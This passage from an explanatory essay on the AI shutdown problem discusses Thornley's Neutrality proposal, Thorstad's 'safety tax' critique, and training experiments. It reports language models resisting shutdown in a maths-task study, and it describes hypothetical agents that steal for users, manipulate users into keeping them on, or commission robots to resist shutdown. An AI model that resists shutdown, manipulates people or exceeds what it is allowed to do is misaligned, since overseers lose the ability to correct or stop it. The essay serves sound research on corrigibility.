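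Completing the preferences would remove the agent's unwillingness to give anything up to influence when it is shut down. In the example, the longer life is worth two more paperclips to an agent that counts them all, so it would give up as many as 1.6 paperclips to raise the chance of that life from 10 to 90 percent, just as the completed agent would pay up to $1.20 for A. A different completion could rank longer lives so low that the agent would give up paperclips to be shut down. A completed agent doesn't try to influence shutdown only if the difference in value is too small to justify what it would give up, so when resisting takes few resources, only a very small difference would keep it from resisting.

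But the gaps aren't enough on their own. Suppose a POST-agent compared lotteries by checking whether one has a higher average on every completion of its preferences. One completion counts only paperclips, and it favours resisting. Another subtracts one paperclip from the total for each longer life, which makes allowing shutdown worth 1.1 and resisting worth 0.9. The completions disagree, so the agent would have a gap between allowing and resisting, and might do either. The same problem arose when the Caprice Rule allowed an agent to pay for a better chance of B. The condition against costly shifts solves it, but agents that have gaps and average their scores don't satisfy that condition.

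The proposal also faces some of the difficulties of choosing under uncertainty. To extend POST from trajectories to lotteries, Thornley assumes that competent agents satisfy Negative Dominance and two other conditions. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when an agent has enough gaps in its preferences, and Thornley accepts that his neutral agents violate independence. This exposes them to other money pumps, which could give them a reason to change their preferences. He argues that changing them would probably be difficult and resource-intensive, and that neutral agents would use the method that takes the fewest resources, which people are likely to notice. He relies on resolute choice to handle money pumps that target gaps.

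Neutrality also doesn't rule out resisting shutdown unless resisting would leave the agent worse off at some length of life and no better off at any other. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch just because the spot is convenient, and moving the factory would then mean making fewer paperclips. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also pay in advance for a robot that will resist on its behalf if a coin toss goes well. In one of his examples, a money-making agent would build the robot if it were free but not if it cost a dollar, so he suggests making such commitments expensive.

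The gaps in this agent's preferences would matter mainly in training, where it learns to choose randomly between different lengths of life. Thornley shows that, with some further conditions, a neutral agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Its preferences are complete over all the lotteries it will face once deployed, because each gives some probability to every length of life. It can still invest, such as by giving up $1 now for $3 later. It does give up chances to extend its life, but it doesn't need to refuse a series of trades to do so.

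### How much should a designer give up?

Neutrality can greatly reduce what an agent earns for its user. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent tries to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally, with a 1 percent chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 percent chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way. Earning the dollar legally leaves the user with $100 on average, and stealing with only $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

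The agent prefers stealing, so it forgoes no gain by its own standards, but the user misses out on $97. Thornley replies that any agent whose goals differ from ours will sometimes do things we don't like, and that this one at least lets us shut it down. Designers can then retrain it to care about not stealing as well as money. If stealing is worth nothing to it and working is worth $1, it chooses to work.

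In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this kind of training imposes a high *safety tax*, meaning that it makes the system safer but greatly reduces its performance. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies to such comparisons that the tax dodger prefers staying out of jail, while a neutral agent has no preference between a longer life and a shorter one. This shows that the agent is reasoning correctly from its preferences, but not that people should want an agent with those preferences.

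In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a simple grid. It normally has two moves, but it can press a button to get three more and reach more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while an agent trained to be neutral presses it only half of the time. If the short run yields one coin and the long run 100, the neutral agent collects 50.5 on average instead of 100. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins within reach grows, but in this example it is never more than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

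In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents in such grids to be useful and neutral by reducing the reward when an agent repeatedly chose runs of the same length. They count an agent as useful if it does well given the length of its run. Choosing a short run therefore doesn't lower its score, and the measure leaves out the coins that concern Thorstad.

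Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that they recognise their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, which is closer to the number of coins an agent can expect to collect.

Whether neutrality is worth the lost earnings depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown and how much harm they could do. Suppose a system would earn its owner $1 million, a neutral version would earn $500,000, and successful resistance would cause $100 million of damage. Neutrality is then worth the lost $500,000 if it lowers the chance of successful resistance by more than half a percentage point. If resistance could cause an existential catastrophe, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

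Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show a high risk of catastrophic resistance. In the most thorough test he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for two, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. These results show that clear instructions help, but the task involved no serious harm, and the results provide little evidence about agents that have a strong reason of their own to stay on.

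Designers might also make agents safe to shut down without relying on preferential gaps between longer and shorter lives. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the agent's task could outweigh disobeying one. The agent could then prefer a longer life to a shorter one and still comply. But it has to learn what counts as evading shutdown, which Thornley considers difficult because it depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it manipulates a user into leaving it on, but not if it satisfies the user so well that they choose to leave it on. He proposes Neutrality as a further line of defence in case training fails to make an agent reliably averse to resisting.

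Designers can also reduce the safety tax by controlling the length of the run themselves. In Thorstad's grid, the neutral agent misses coins because it must decide whether to press the button. If a person presses it instead, the agent gets five moves and collects as many coins as it can. This works only when people can tell that a longer run is worthwhile, so the tax is likely to be highest when the agent knows much more than they do about what it could achieve with more time.
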